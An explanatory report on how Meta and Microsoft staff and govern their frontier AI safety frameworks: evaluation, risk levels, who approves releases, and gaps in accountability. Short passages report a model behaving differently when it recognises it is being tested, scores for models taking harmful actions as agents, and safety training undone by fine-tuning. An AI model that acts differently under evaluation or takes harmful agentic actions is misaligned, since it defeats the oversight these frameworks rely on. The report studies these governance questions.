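# Who administers frontier safety frameworks at Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Chinese AI developers

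## What does administering a frontier safety framework involve?

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will test its most capable models for severe risks and what it will do if one turns out to be dangerous. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most frameworks focus on help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, on advanced cyber capabilities and on models that act autonomously. A minority also cover other harms, such as unlawful discrimination at scale. Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. Some developers have two documents. OpenAI wrote a second, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 to meet Californian and European law, and it keeps the Preparedness Framework for its own approach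 to the most serious risks.

Administering a framework means doing the work the company promised in it: writing and updating the text, running the tests, assigning risk levels, approving releases and checking that everyone followed the rules. It matters who does this work because a company can have a long, careful framework and still leave it to a few overworked staff whom nobody consults before a launch.

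### Where the idea came from

The idea comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and was still called ARC Evals in 2023. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) proposed that each developer state what level of capability it could handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to continue deploying models or scaling them up.

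METR's main example was biological weapons. If a model could help someone build one, its developer would have to prevent any user from getting that help and protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. If the developer could not block such requests, it would have to refrain from deploying the model, even inside the company. If its security was too weak, it would have to lock down the weights as far as it could and build no more models of that kind until its security improved.

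METR thought this could appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who found the worry premature, since test results would determine when to stop. It also expected voluntary commitments to fall short, and hoped that the companies' experience, and the people who had gained it, would later help regulators. It listed five components of a good policy: limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. Under accountability, METR asked how a developer ensures that its staff carry out the commitments as intended, how outsiders can verify this, and how the developer avoids changing the policy in a rushed or opaque way.

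Anthropic (2023) published the first company policy on 19 September 2023, a week before METR's post. OpenAI followed with a beta version of its Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind with its framework on 17 May 2024. Four days later, the UK and South Korean governments opened the AI Seoul Summit by announcing that sixteen companies had agreed to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) (the Seoul commitments). According to the UK government's press release, the companies' promises included accountable governance structures, public transparency and, in extreme cases, a refusal to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate. Companies without a framework had until the AI Action Summit in France, in February 2025, to publish one.

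Four more companies joined later, bringing the total to twenty. At the end of 2025, METR's index of these documents, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, listed frameworks from twelve of them: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. Six signatories had published none: the Chinese developers Zhipu AI (now trading as Z.ai), MiniMax and 01.AI, as well as Mistral AI, Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. The other two were IBM, which had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, which had a framework for AI on its devices. Alibaba and DeepSeek were not signatories.

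The French deadline clearly affected when companies published their frameworks. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) dated every public version of the twelve frameworks and found that seven first appeared between 3 and 17 February 2025, including those of Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI (whose text was a draft). These dates alone don't show whether a company already had the staff and procedures its framework describes or had to create them afterwards.

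Two legal instruments have since made these frameworks more consequential. The EU Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet the EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models, and its section on severe risks is the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has required large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it since 1 January 2026.

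In September 2026 Zhu still counted the same twelve publishers of frontier safety frameworks. In July the reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) were still urging Mistral, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek to publish one. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, and its index grades nine companies. Zhu's count leaves out a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework that Shanghai AI Lab wrote with Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation.

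### One model from training to release

Suppose a hypothetical developer, like the one in METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), is training a model called Heron. It expects Heron to be better at biology and programming than any model it has sold before.

Someone first has to do *threat modelling*, which means working out how Heron could contribute to a catastrophe: who the attacker might be, what that person lacks, and which of those gaps a model could fill. OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. The developer uses the threat model to set a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which it must add safeguards. Heron's developer borrows one of OpenAI's thresholds, which a model reaches if it gives a novice (anyone with a basic technical background in the field) meaningful help in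 creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Every later step refers back to this threshold, so whoever writes it needs to know a good deal of biology.

The next step is *evaluation*. Evaluators usually begin with cheap automated tests that serve as proxies for the dangerous capability, and they decide in advance what score would cause concern. At OpenAI, a low score can help rule out that a model has reached the threshold, but a high score is inconclusive and leads to slower tests, such as trials in which human specialists try to get dangerous help from the model, or tests by outside evaluators. Evaluators also have to push the model hard, which is called elicitation, because a half-hearted test understates what a determined user could get from it. OpenAI therefore treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can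 do. Only seven of the twelve frameworks compared in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) contain a commitment to full elicitation.

Suppose Heron scores above the line on questions about failed laboratory procedures, and two outside virologists disagree about how much a novice would really gain. Somebody must now *assign a risk level*, and no formula does this. OpenAI says it makes a holistic judgement based on all the evidence, and has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. Heron's developer is similarly cautious and puts the model in the higher tier.

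That decision triggers *safeguards*. Engineers train Heron to refuse certain requests, add classifiers (smaller programs that scan conversations for dangerous content) and tighten access to the weights, for example by requiring approval from several people.

The developer then assesses the *residual risk*, the risk that remains after these steps, which depends heavily on how the developer plans to distribute Heron. If Heron runs only on the developer's own servers, staff can watch how people use it and close an abuser's account. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can download and alter the model. Z.ai and Concordia AI wrote guidance for this case, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). It observes that safety training is then the only mitigation that still applies, and that an outsider can undo it with a small number of harmful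 training examples. It recommends that developers assess the worst version of the model that a well-resourced outsider could produce and set their thresholds lower than for a closed model. It also says that estimates of residual risk are more uncertain for open-weight models and that developers should report that uncertainty.

The next step is the *release decision*, which is whether to deploy Heron, hold it back, or ask for more testing or safeguards. Under OpenAI's rules, a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels stays unreleased until further measures bring the risk down. Intermediate options include opening the model to vetted researchers first. Pressure is greatest at this stage because Heron now has a launch date and perhaps waiting customers. A developer that publishes weights can't reverse a release, since nobody can recall copies that others have downloaded.

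At launch, the developer *publishes* a model report (which many companies call a system card or model card) recording what it tested and which safeguards it added. *Later checks* continue for as long as Heron is in use, because users find new ways to get round the refusals and engineers connect the model to new tools. Tse and colleagues recommend that the developer re-test the affected parts after any material change of this sort. OpenAI reviews every six months whether the report on each of its most capable models needs an update, and reassesses its Frontier Governance Framework at least once a year. Frameworks themselves change quickly. METR's *Published company policies* records that Anthropic's policy went from version 1.0 to version 3.4 in less than three years.

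### Six questions to ask of any developer

Each of Heron's steps needed a person or committee with the knowledge to take it and the authority to put it into effect. Six questions cover all the steps.

1. *Who writes and amends the document?* Whoever holds the pen can move the threshold that Heron crossed. Zhu compared twelve pairs of successive versions from seven developers and counted 306 material changes to existing commitments, of which 230 weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Language models helped with the coding, and no human other than Zhu coded independently, so the exact share is soft.
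2. *Who runs the evaluations?* It could be the researchers who trained the model, a separate team or an outside contractor. The researchers know the model best and have the most to lose from a bad result.
3. *Who assigns the risk level?* When two virologists disagree, the level depends on who hears them and whether that person can follow the dispute.
4. *Who approves release?* This includes whether anyone besides the chief executive can stop a launch. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of its executives.
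5. *Who checks that the rules were followed?* An evaluation that staff skipped or cut short leaves no trace in a model report unless somebody goes looking for it.
6. *With how many people and what resources?* Elicitation takes expert time and computing power, and both compete with the next product.

Published frameworks answer these questions less fully than they first appear to. METR found an accountability element in all twelve frameworks, but it counted a stated intention to set up internal and external oversight, which a company can give without naming anyone. Half a year later, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers looked for clear decision authority and reported that even the fuller, updated frameworks sometimes lacked it.

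### Risk owners, lines of defence and dedicated units

Two ideas from corporate risk management recur in frontier safety frameworks. A *risk owner* is a person whom the company makes personally responsible for managing a particular risk. *Lines of defence* separate the people who take a risk from those who oversee it and those who audit both. In Heron's case, the first line is the teams that build and ship the model, the second is the risk and compliance staff who set limits and monitor those teams, and the third is the internal auditors. This separation is meant to prevent a manager whose bonus depends on Heron's launch date from being the one interpreting an ambiguous biology result.

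The EU Code makes a similar division. Its signatories assign responsibility for oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance (quoted in Future of Life Institute, 2025). Ownership corresponds roughly to the first line, support and monitoring to the second, and assurance to the third, while oversight falls to senior management or the board.

The drawback of this separation is that auditors rarely know any virology, and compliance staff depend on the teams they oversee for evidence. One solution is a *dedicated preparedness unit*, a named team whose main job is to assess severe risks under the developer's framework. OpenAI's Preparedness team is the best-known example. Its head can propose changes to the Frontier Governance Framework, as can several other senior staff, including the general counsel and the chief information security officer. OpenAI's lawyers run the amendment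 process, and material changes go before a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Alongside the team, a Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models and advises on whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The company's leaders can override its advice, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers want OpenAI to remove that power.

An outsider can therefore answer several of the six questions for OpenAI, at least in outline. However, the Frontier Governance Framework neither gives the number of people who do the work nor names a team responsible for running the evaluations.

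Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI each have a framework, but none has a unit of comparable public standing, so it is harder to identify who administers it. At the three big technology companies, the tasks may well fall to security, legal and research departments that long predate frontier safety frameworks. Such an arrangement could be as serious as OpenAI's, or better staffed, and outsiders still might not be able to tell who makes the decisions. The evidence is scattered across the frameworks themselves, model reports, job advertisements and the companies' actions. At xAI, a much younger company, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

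The main Chinese developers, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, have published no frameworks of their own, so the question is who, if anyone, assesses severe risks there. Z.ai differs from the other two in that it signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 and some of its staff co-wrote Tse and colleagues' guidance for open-weight developers in general.

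## Who administers the framework at Meta?

At Meta, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk hold most of the authority over catastrophic risk. Their powers come from the second version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated 7 April 2026. The framework covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, in which humans can no longer direct or shut down an AI system and have no feasible way to regain that ability. The staff who test the models work mainly in Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division that also builds them.

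### Three stages

Meta divides the work into three stages, which it calls anticipate, evaluate and mitigate, and decide.

Staff *anticipate* a model's risks while it is still being planned. They estimate what it will be able to do, how much computing power it will need and how Meta will deploy it. They then pick comparable models from Meta and its competitors to judge its progress against. They also hold workshops, sometimes with outside experts, to identify new ways a catastrophe could happen and design tests for them. Meta does not name a team for this work. The only identifiable owner is the Director, who is responsible for carrying out the whole cycle of risk assessment and mitigation.

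*Evaluate and mitigate* starts with a risk assessment that may involve engineers, product managers, lawyers, staff from security, privacy and policy, and company leaders. Meta has no fixed list of tests, so staff choose them based on the capabilities the model shows. They withhold some tests from the teams that train the model, to reduce the chance that training is tuned to them. The Chief AI Officer and the Director then assign a risk level based on the model before Meta added safeguards. A model is "high" risk if releasing it could substantially contribute to a catastrophic scenario, which Meta defines as being a material factor in it. A model is "critical" if continued development alone could do so, or if releasing it would be the essential factor in such a scenario and no safeguard would help. All other models are "moderate or lower".

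How much the two must rely on their own judgement depends on the risk. For most cyberattacks, Meta rates a model's risk as moderate or lower if it solves fewer than 75% of simple hacking challenges in every category, with ten attempts at each. If it reaches 75% in any category, Meta treats it as high risk and holds back that deployment until staff have tested it on harder and more realistic attacks. Meta sets no such threshold for biology. If Heron had been a Meta model, the dispute between the two virologists would have gone to the Chief AI Officer and the Director, and the framework doesn't require either of them to have training in biology. Meta's example targets for safeguards would have a high-risk model refuse, or answer safely, at least 80% of the questions in BioTIER, a set of dangerous biology requests, and at least 40% when testers use tricks to get round its refusals.

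At the *decide* stage, staff assess the residual risk. The relevant research or product teams review this assessment, with reviewers from other disciplines "as needed". The Chief AI Officer or the Director then asks for more tests, requires more safeguards or approves the model.

Meta uses a lines of defence model but doesn't specify which team belongs to which line. The Director reports to the executive who runs the lab, so the Director seems to be part of the first line. An "internal governance function" comes closest to a second line. It periodically reviews Meta's risk management and oversees compliance by product teams, but it isn't clear whether Meta counts the lab that trains its models as a product team. The framework mentions no internal auditors.

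Meta also requires a risk review for every launch across the company, in which reviewers check beforehand that the safeguards are in place. This could be a serious obstacle to a bad release, but Meta doesn't explain who runs the review, whether the reviewers could follow an argument about virology, or whether they can stop a launch. The board oversees product and regulatory compliance in general, but the framework gives it no specific role in approving a model.

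### Who can approve a model, and who can stop one?

Meta's framework is inconsistent about who can approve a model's release. Its description of the decision stage allows either the Chief AI Officer or the Director to approve a model, but its description of accountability requires "the approval of the Chief AI Officer" for deployment, after consultation with relevant teams. Perhaps either of them can send a model back for more work, but only the Chief AI Officer can release it. Or perhaps the Chief AI Officer can leave routine approvals to the Director.

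The Director cannot veto a model's approval under either passage. One lets the Chief AI Officer approve a model alone, and the other requires the Chief AI Officer to consult people but not to get their agreement. The Director has more power over the risk level, because Meta assigns that decision to the Chief AI Officer "and" the Director. A Director who thought Heron was high risk could refuse to agree to a lower level. The framework has no procedure for breaking such a deadlock, but it would probably not last long, since the Chief AI Officer supervises the Director.

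Putting both posts in the same chain of command has an advantage, because the executive who controls the staff and computing power can delay a training run or move engineers onto safeguards without asking anyone. A risk officer in another department might have to ask for staff and computing power. Meta also requires the Chief AI Officer to give the Director enough people, money and computing power to do state-of-the-art work. But the same executive is responsible for the quality of the models and how quickly they are released. If he is in a hurry, the framework gives the Director no obvious person to appeal to.

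A reporting channel could have filled this gap, but when Meta published the framework, it had a general whistleblower policy and was still developing a protocol for reporting breaches of the framework and serious dangers to the public. Meta promises to let staff report confidentially or anonymously, keep them informed and protect them from retaliation. All reports will go to the internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director. If an employee reports that the Chief AI Officer cut a test short, he will therefore be among those who receive the complaint. It helps that the internal governance function will receive it too, though Meta hasn't said what that function could do about it.

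Meta must update the framework at least every twelve months, or sooner if it has reason to doubt that the framework is adequate or that staff are following it. The Director and the Chief AI Officer also confirm each update, and Meta publishes it with a justification. The framework does not mention a board committee like the one that considers OpenAI's changes.

### What changed from the 2025 version

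The earlier version, the Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 (Meta, 2025), gave none of these powers to a named role.

| | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who settles the risk level | "Senior-level decision-makers" | Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk |
| Who decides on release | "A leadership team" | Chief AI Officer or Director in one passage; approval of the Chief AI Officer in another |
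| High risk | Model gives significant uplift towards a threat scenario. "Do not release" | Release could substantially contribute to a threat scenario. "Deploy with mitigations" |
| Critical risk | Model would uniquely enable a threat scenario. "Stop development" | Further development could substantially contribute to a threat scenario, or release would uniquely enable one and no safeguard helps. "Develop with mitigations" |
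| Who can use a critical model | "A small number of experts" | Those who pass "heightened access controls" |

The new version is clearer about who decides, because it specifies two office-holders instead of "a leadership team". An outsider, or a court, can now ask what those two people knew and when. Under the earlier wording, nobody outside Meta could tell how many people decided, or whether any of them worked on risk.

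It is harder to say whether the limits became weaker. The 2026 text replaced "stop development" with "develop with mitigations", but the 2025 text also allowed Meta to carry on if it could reduce the risk. The 2026 text still comes close to requiring a stop, because Meta will continue developing a critical model only once it has completed its risk assessments and proved that its safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. However, the table of thresholds in the same document requires only that catastrophic risks be "within acceptable levels", and Meta doesn't define "acceptable". Whoever applies the framework can choose which of these two conditions to use.

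Two of Meta's 2025 commitments were firmer than the newer ones. Meta promised to pause development while it investigated a model that seemed to uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario, and to let only a small number of experts access such a model. The newer access controls apply only as far as is technically feasible and "commercially practicable", though the 2025 protections against theft already had the same qualification.

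However, the threshold for the upper levels is now lower. A model can meet it if it could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe, even if there are other ways to cause one. Meta also added loss of control as a risk category and promised to publish a report with each frontier release, covering the evidence and the internal process behind the recommendation to deploy the model.

### The people behind the titles

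The Chief AI Officer is Alexandr Wang, who founded the data-labelling company Scale AI and joined Meta in June 2025. He leads Meta Superintelligence Labs, according to Meta's page *Alexandr Wang*. Fortune (2025) reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, created this division by combining the company's AI businesses and projects, and appointed Wang at the same time. In August 2025 Meta split the division into four teams. Built In's *Inside Meta Superintelligence Labs* lists Wang as head of one of them, TBD Lab, which was to develop the language models behind the Meta AI assistant. The person who approves Meta's models was therefore directly in charge of building them, in addition to leading the whole division.

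In September 2026, during a public dispute about whether to slow AI development, Wang wrote that AI labs should have external evaluators and independent oversight of their safety criteria for launches, according to Asianet Newsable's *META's Zuckerberg, Wang Push Back On Calls To Slow AI Progress*. The April framework provides no such independent oversight, since the criteria are in a document that he and the Director confirm. In the same exchange, Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed a Muse model for several months to work on safety and security. The framework gives the chief executive no role in such a decision, although he very likely had one in this case.

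The Director is harder to identify. Meta's framework and the governance sections of its Muse model reports give the title but no name. The most likely candidate is Summer Yue. TBPN's *Meta's Super Intelligence Lab talent surge* (2025), a digest of a technology talk show, reported that "Summer U", Scale AI's vice-president of research, was joining Wang at Meta to work on alignment and safety. This is almost certainly Yue with her surname misspelt. She was the contact for Meta's first Muse report in April 2026. She shared that role with a colleague, Nathaniel Li, in June, and Li was the only contact in July. Yue may have been the Director in April and someone else may have taken over by July, or Li may just have coordinated the later reports. If Yue was the Director, Meta's risk lead had worked at Wang's previous company before assessing models for him.

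All three Muse reports list as authors the "MSL Preparedness & Red Teaming & Alignment Team" (MSL is Meta Superintelligence Labs) and the "AI Security Team", which do the testing. Meta therefore has something like a dedicated preparedness unit, though the first team's name suggests that assessing severe risks is one of several jobs. Red teaming means attacking a model to find its weaknesses, and alignment means training it to behave as its developer intends, so the same group may be both shaping the model's behaviour and judging it.

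Neither the framework nor the governance sections of the reports give a headcount. The amount of work suggests more than a handful of people, since Meta produced three reports within about ten weeks, the first over 150 pages, the third over 110, and the second shorter than either. Meta has kept releasing models since then, and a newer one, Muse Wonder, has already replaced Muse Spark 1.3, according to *Muse Spark 1.3*, a page by the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis.

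Two job boards, Gravityer and Jobverse, reposted Meta advertisements for AI safety researchers, one of them for a team called Safety Alignment. The preferred candidate has trained language models to follow safety policies, built datasets of adversarial and borderline requests, and quickly fixed weaknesses in a model. This is work on safeguards, which the framework needs, but it is different from deciding whether a model would help someone make a weapon. Two advertisements are too few to tell whether Meta was also hiring people to make that judgment.

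The reorganisations also show no clear trend. In October 2025 Meta laid off staff in FAIR, its long-standing fundamental research lab, and its best-known scientist, Yann LeCun, resigned, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta Slashes Metaverse Jobs and Names Ex-Trump Adviser Dina Powell McCormick President*. The Muse reports do not list FAIR as an author, so these cuts are weak evidence of any change in the capacity to assess severe risks.

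In June 2026 Meta hired the three founders of Virtue AI, a start-up that makes security tools for companies' AI systems, along with other members of their team, according to Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026). One of the founders, Dawn Song, is among the world's most cited researchers in computer security. Wallstreetcn's *计算机安全第一人宋晓冬，加入Meta*, a Chinese-language article, reports that she became a vice-president of AI research and answers to Nat Friedman, another leader of Meta Superintelligence Labs. She does not report to the Director of Alignment and Risk, who carries out the framework. Vice-presidents outrank directors in most American companies, so the new security group may have more standing inside Meta than the director does. It is not yet public whether the group's members help assess the Muse models.

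### What the Muse reports disclose

Meta first applied the new framework, dated 7 April 2026, to Muse Spark, which it released that month. On 8 April, the company described its safety work in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, contains the full evidence.

Meta's staff rated Muse Spark high risk for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards. It did much better than human experts on tests of biological knowledge and laboratory problem-solving, and they could not rule out that it would substantially contribute to a catastrophe. They then trained it to refuse dangerous requests and added systems to detect persistent misuse. The version in Meta AI refused or safely handled 98% of the BioTIER requests, well above the framework's illustrative 80%, and Meta rated the residual risk moderate or lower. It rated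 cyber and loss-of-control risk moderate or lower even before safeguards.

Meta acknowledged a gap in this assessment, which had concentrated on help for less skilled attackers and on known weapons. It believed that Muse Spark might pose similar risks in the hands of highly skilled groups trying to develop new biological weapons, but postponed a full assessment until a future deployment "triggered" one. The framework has no rule for when that happens, so the Director presumably decides.

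Meta did most of the testing itself, with outside help in particular areas. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, found that Muse Spark recognised tests as tests more often than any model Apollo had examined before. A model that knows it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would. Meta's staff followed this up and found signs of changed behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities or affected the launch decision. According to the University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta's New AI Model*, Meta also used PropensityBench, a test that researchers at the university developed with Scale AI, Wang's former company. For a later model, Meta named Deloitte, Faculty, Frontier Design and SecureBio as consultants on biological and chemical risk. Meta's accounts of the launch decision,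 however, mention only its own staff.

Meta's fullest account is the one for Muse Spark. Meta names the Chief AI Officer and the Director as the "key decision-makers" on the risk level. It says they regularly consulted the legal, policy, risk and compliance teams, and that this review led to agreement on the scope of deployment and "sign-off" on the risk levels. This broadly matches the framework and shows that the two posts existed in practice. But the passage is about the risk level and doesn't make clear who gave final approval for release, a point on which the framework contradicts itself. Meta also doesn't mention any disagreement or say whether one of the other teams could have refused to sign.

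The framework's illustrative criteria for loss of control include a 50% limit on Agentic Misalignment, a test of how often a model takes harmful actions when it works as an agent. Muse Spark scored 47.7%, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 51.4%, and models from OpenAI and Anthropic scored zero. The next full version of Muse Spark scored 1.1%. The 2025 framework did not cover loss of control, so Meta published this limit at almost the same time as a model that only just met it. Meta describes the limit as open to revision and applies it only to models with certain abilities. There is no evidence that anyone set the limit to suit Muse Spark, but the two people who confirm the limits also rated the model. An independent author or reviewer would have made that suspicion much easier to dismiss.

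Meta disclosed less about the decision in its later reports. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026), dated 3 June, covers a version in which several copies of the model reason together at length. Meta again mentions oversight by the two posts, in partnership with the other teams. Meta's staff repeated only some of the tests and did not remeasure the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Meta explained that users could reach this version only through a chat window, without the tools an attack would need, and that earlier tests had assumed such tools. This reasoning seems sound.

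Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) followed on 9 July and covered a riskier release. Outside developers could now connect the model to their own software and tools, and its first-attempt success rate on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, rose from 65.4% to 92.9%. For the first time, Meta could not rule out high cyber risk before safeguards, in addition to the high biological risk it had already found. After safeguards, it again put the residual risk at moderate or lower. Yet the section on governance is a single paragraph, which refers to the framework's "oversight and decision-making processes" and names neither the Chief AI Officer nor the Director. The two may well have done the same work as in April, but readers cannot confirm this from the July report.

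## Who administers the framework at Microsoft?

Under Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, senior executives who run its company-wide AI governance programme make the final decision on a high-risk model. Microsoft doesn't say who they are, or which teams test and score the model beforehand. It published the framework in February 2025, around the French deadline, and revised it in February 2026. OpenAI's second document has the same title.

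At Meta, the executive who builds the models also approves them. Microsoft seems to separate these two jobs, which would be an advantage, but it hasn't disclosed enough to show that it does so for every model.

### From the first benchmark to approval

Suppose Heron were a Microsoft model. Staff would start with what Microsoft calls leading indicators, which are benchmarks of general reasoning, science and mathematics, reasoning over long texts, spatial understanding, planning and tool use, and software engineering. Microsoft uses these benchmarks, though none measures danger directly, because a model without strong general abilities is unlikely to be much help to someone building a weapon. It can then save the expensive tests for the few models that need them. Staff run the benchmarks during and at the end of the main phase of training, after the later training that turns the model into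 a product, and before release, and repeat them at least every six months.

Any model "demonstrating frontier capabilities" then goes through a deeper assessment. Microsoft sets no score that triggers this assessment, so whoever reads the benchmark results has a lot of discretion over whether the demanding part of the framework applies.

The deeper assessment includes elicitation, in which testers fine-tune Heron, improve the prompts, connect it to tools or set several copies to work together. They must also record their method, their assumptions and any doubts about the tests' validity. A dispute between two virologists could therefore reach the executives in writing, if whoever compiles the file includes it. Microsoft also considers how much the model adds to what people can already get elsewhere, including from open-weight models, so the same model could receive a lower rating a year later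 because freely available models had caught up.

Staff then score the model as low, medium, high or critical for each dangerous capability. Heron would be high risk if it gave meaningful help to someone with, for example, a science degree in developing and delivering a known biological weapon. It would be critical if it made the same task much easier for a person with little skill. Microsoft can release models that score low or medium under its ordinary rules. High and critical models need further review, stronger protection against theft and other safeguards.

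After adding the safeguards, staff score Heron again, and its risk must now be low or medium. If Microsoft can't reduce the risk enough, it promises to pause development and deployment until better safeguards exist. This commitment is firmer than the wording in Meta's table of thresholds.

The last step is a written recommendation to the "Executive Officers responsible for Microsoft's AI governance program (or their delegates)". It must contain an argument that the remaining risk is low or medium, that the model's benefits outweigh that risk, and that the safeguards and documentation allow a secure release. The executives or their delegates approve or reject it. They must also judge whether their colleagues made a good-faith attempt to find out what the model can do, which would be difficult for anyone who sees only the finished documentation.

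This procedure can't yet score two of the five capabilities that Microsoft tracks. It has thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for cyberattacks and for advanced autonomy, but none for loss of control or harmful manipulation. Microsoft added both in 2026 and says it is still researching how to test for them and how much risk to accept. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) counts the update on loss of control among the company's advances in readiness, but also says that the 2026 changes to the framework "do not reflect shifts in operational policy". If so, the new categories have not yet changed what staff must do before a release. Meta has published at least an illustrative limit for loss of control.

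### Named and unnamed roles

| Task | Who does it, according to the framework |
|---|---|
| Reviewing changes to the framework | Chief Responsible AI Officer |
| Running the leading-indicator benchmarks | Not stated |
| Running the deeper assessment | Not stated, with qualified outsiders where appropriate |
| Deciding whether to involve outside testers | "Internal experts" independent of the model's developers |
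| Scoring the model before and after safeguards | Not stated |
| Writing the recommendation | Not stated |
| Approving release | Executive Officers or their delegates |
| Oversight and audit | Internal audit and the board |

Microsoft promises to keep only the choice of outside testers independent of the model's developers. Under these rules, the people who trained Heron could run the tests, score the results and write the recommendation to release it. Microsoft may well separate these jobs in practice, but it hasn't committed to doing so.

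The executives are easier to guess. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, fit the framework's description better than anyone else Microsoft names. According to the transparency report, they lead a Responsible AI Council that holds quarterly oversight meetings. Mustafa Suleyman runs Microsoft AI, the division that builds the company's most advanced models. If Smith and Scott approve models, the division needs approval from people outside its own chain of command.

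However, a council that meets quarterly can't easily handle individual launches, so the delegates may make many of the launch decisions. Microsoft doesn't say how senior a delegate must be, and nothing in the framework prevents the executives from choosing someone inside Microsoft AI.

Natasha Crampton, the Chief Responsible AI Officer, reviews changes to the framework before Microsoft adopts them, but the text doesn't require her consent. Microsoft must discuss possible improvements at least once a year and publish any material revision within 30 days.

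The audit arrangements are even less detailed. Microsoft states that the framework falls under its general corporate procedures, "including independent internal audit and board oversight", but doesn't say how often auditors examine a frontier assessment or whether they have ever done so. The company's responsible AI leaders regularly brief the board's environmental, social and public policy committee. These briefings inform directors about the programme but give them no part in approving a particular model. Staff can report concerns anonymously through existing channels, but Microsoft doesn't say who receives complaints about the framework, whereas Meta plans to send such reports to its Chief AI Officer, among others.

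### Which models count

The framework covers models that fall under the frontier rules in the EU AI Act, SB 53 or New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act. It also covers any model, its own or another developer's, that Microsoft has fine-tuned with more than a third of the computing power used to train the base model. If Microsoft doesn't know how much computing power went into another developer's model, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

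This leaves out a large part of Microsoft's business. Its Foundry platform offers other developers' models alongside its own, and its Copilot products can run on them too. The framework would not apply if Microsoft sold another company's model unchanged, or if its engineers first fine-tuned that model with a twentieth of the computing power used to train it. Yet, as Tse and colleagues pointed out, a small amount of fine-tuning can undo a model's safety training.

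Microsoft can reasonably argue that the original developer should already have assessed the model, and that testing everything again would waste scarce expertise. Its wider governance programme also reviews products built on other companies' models. This argument is strong for a model from OpenAI but much weaker for one from a developer without a framework, because nobody may have tested that model for severe risks.

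The rule also matters for Microsoft's own models. In November 2026 the company announced that it would license the weights of its models to customers who want to fine-tune them, according to The Indian Express' *Microsoft takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with cheaper AI models, flexible licensing*. The framework partly covers this, since it lists giving users the ability to fine-tune a model as an example of a change that requires another deeper assessment. But that requirement applies only to models that have already had a deeper assessment.

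### The teams that probably do the work

When describing its safety work, Microsoft repeatedly mentions the Office of Responsible AI, the AI Red Team and the superintelligence team under Microsoft AI.

The Office of Responsible AI mainly advises on products and how people use them. It works with product teams on what Microsoft calls sensitive uses, where an AI system could affect someone's legal status or life chances, injure people or restrict their human rights. Microsoft reviewed more than 450 such cases between July 2025 and June 2026. Over the same period, experts across several teams gave guidance on nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features. In 2025 the Office also started a programme to advise engineers on emerging technologies, such as agents that operate a computer, whose risks no formal policy covers yet. Microsoft doesn't describe the Office as testing whether models could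 help someone build a weapon.

That work is closer to the job of the AI Red Team, which carried out more than 100 operations in 2025, about one and a half times as many as the year before. Other central staff run standard benchmarks, including some on biology research. Microsoft says central teams play a critical role in evaluating its "more capable general-purpose models", so they are the most likely to carry out the deeper assessment. They also have outside help. Over the past year Microsoft worked with eight firms and government institutes that specialise in severe risks such as biological, chemical and cyber weapons. It has testing agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute.

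The superintelligence team builds the models. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026) explains that the team trains for safety and capability in the same process, which penalises both unsafe answers and unnecessary refusals. Microsoft AI also employs its own red teamers. After releasing an image generator in 2025, it built a platform for testing the safety of its products and used it on the generator's next version. All this work belongs to the first line in the lines of defence model.

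An internal rulebook called the Responsible AI Standard connects these teams to the framework. More than 80 employees from over 30 teams helped rewrite it in the past year, and it now contains extra requirements for frontier models. According to the transparency report, a team that follows the Standard also meets the framework's expectations, so an engineer could do much of the work without consulting the framework itself.

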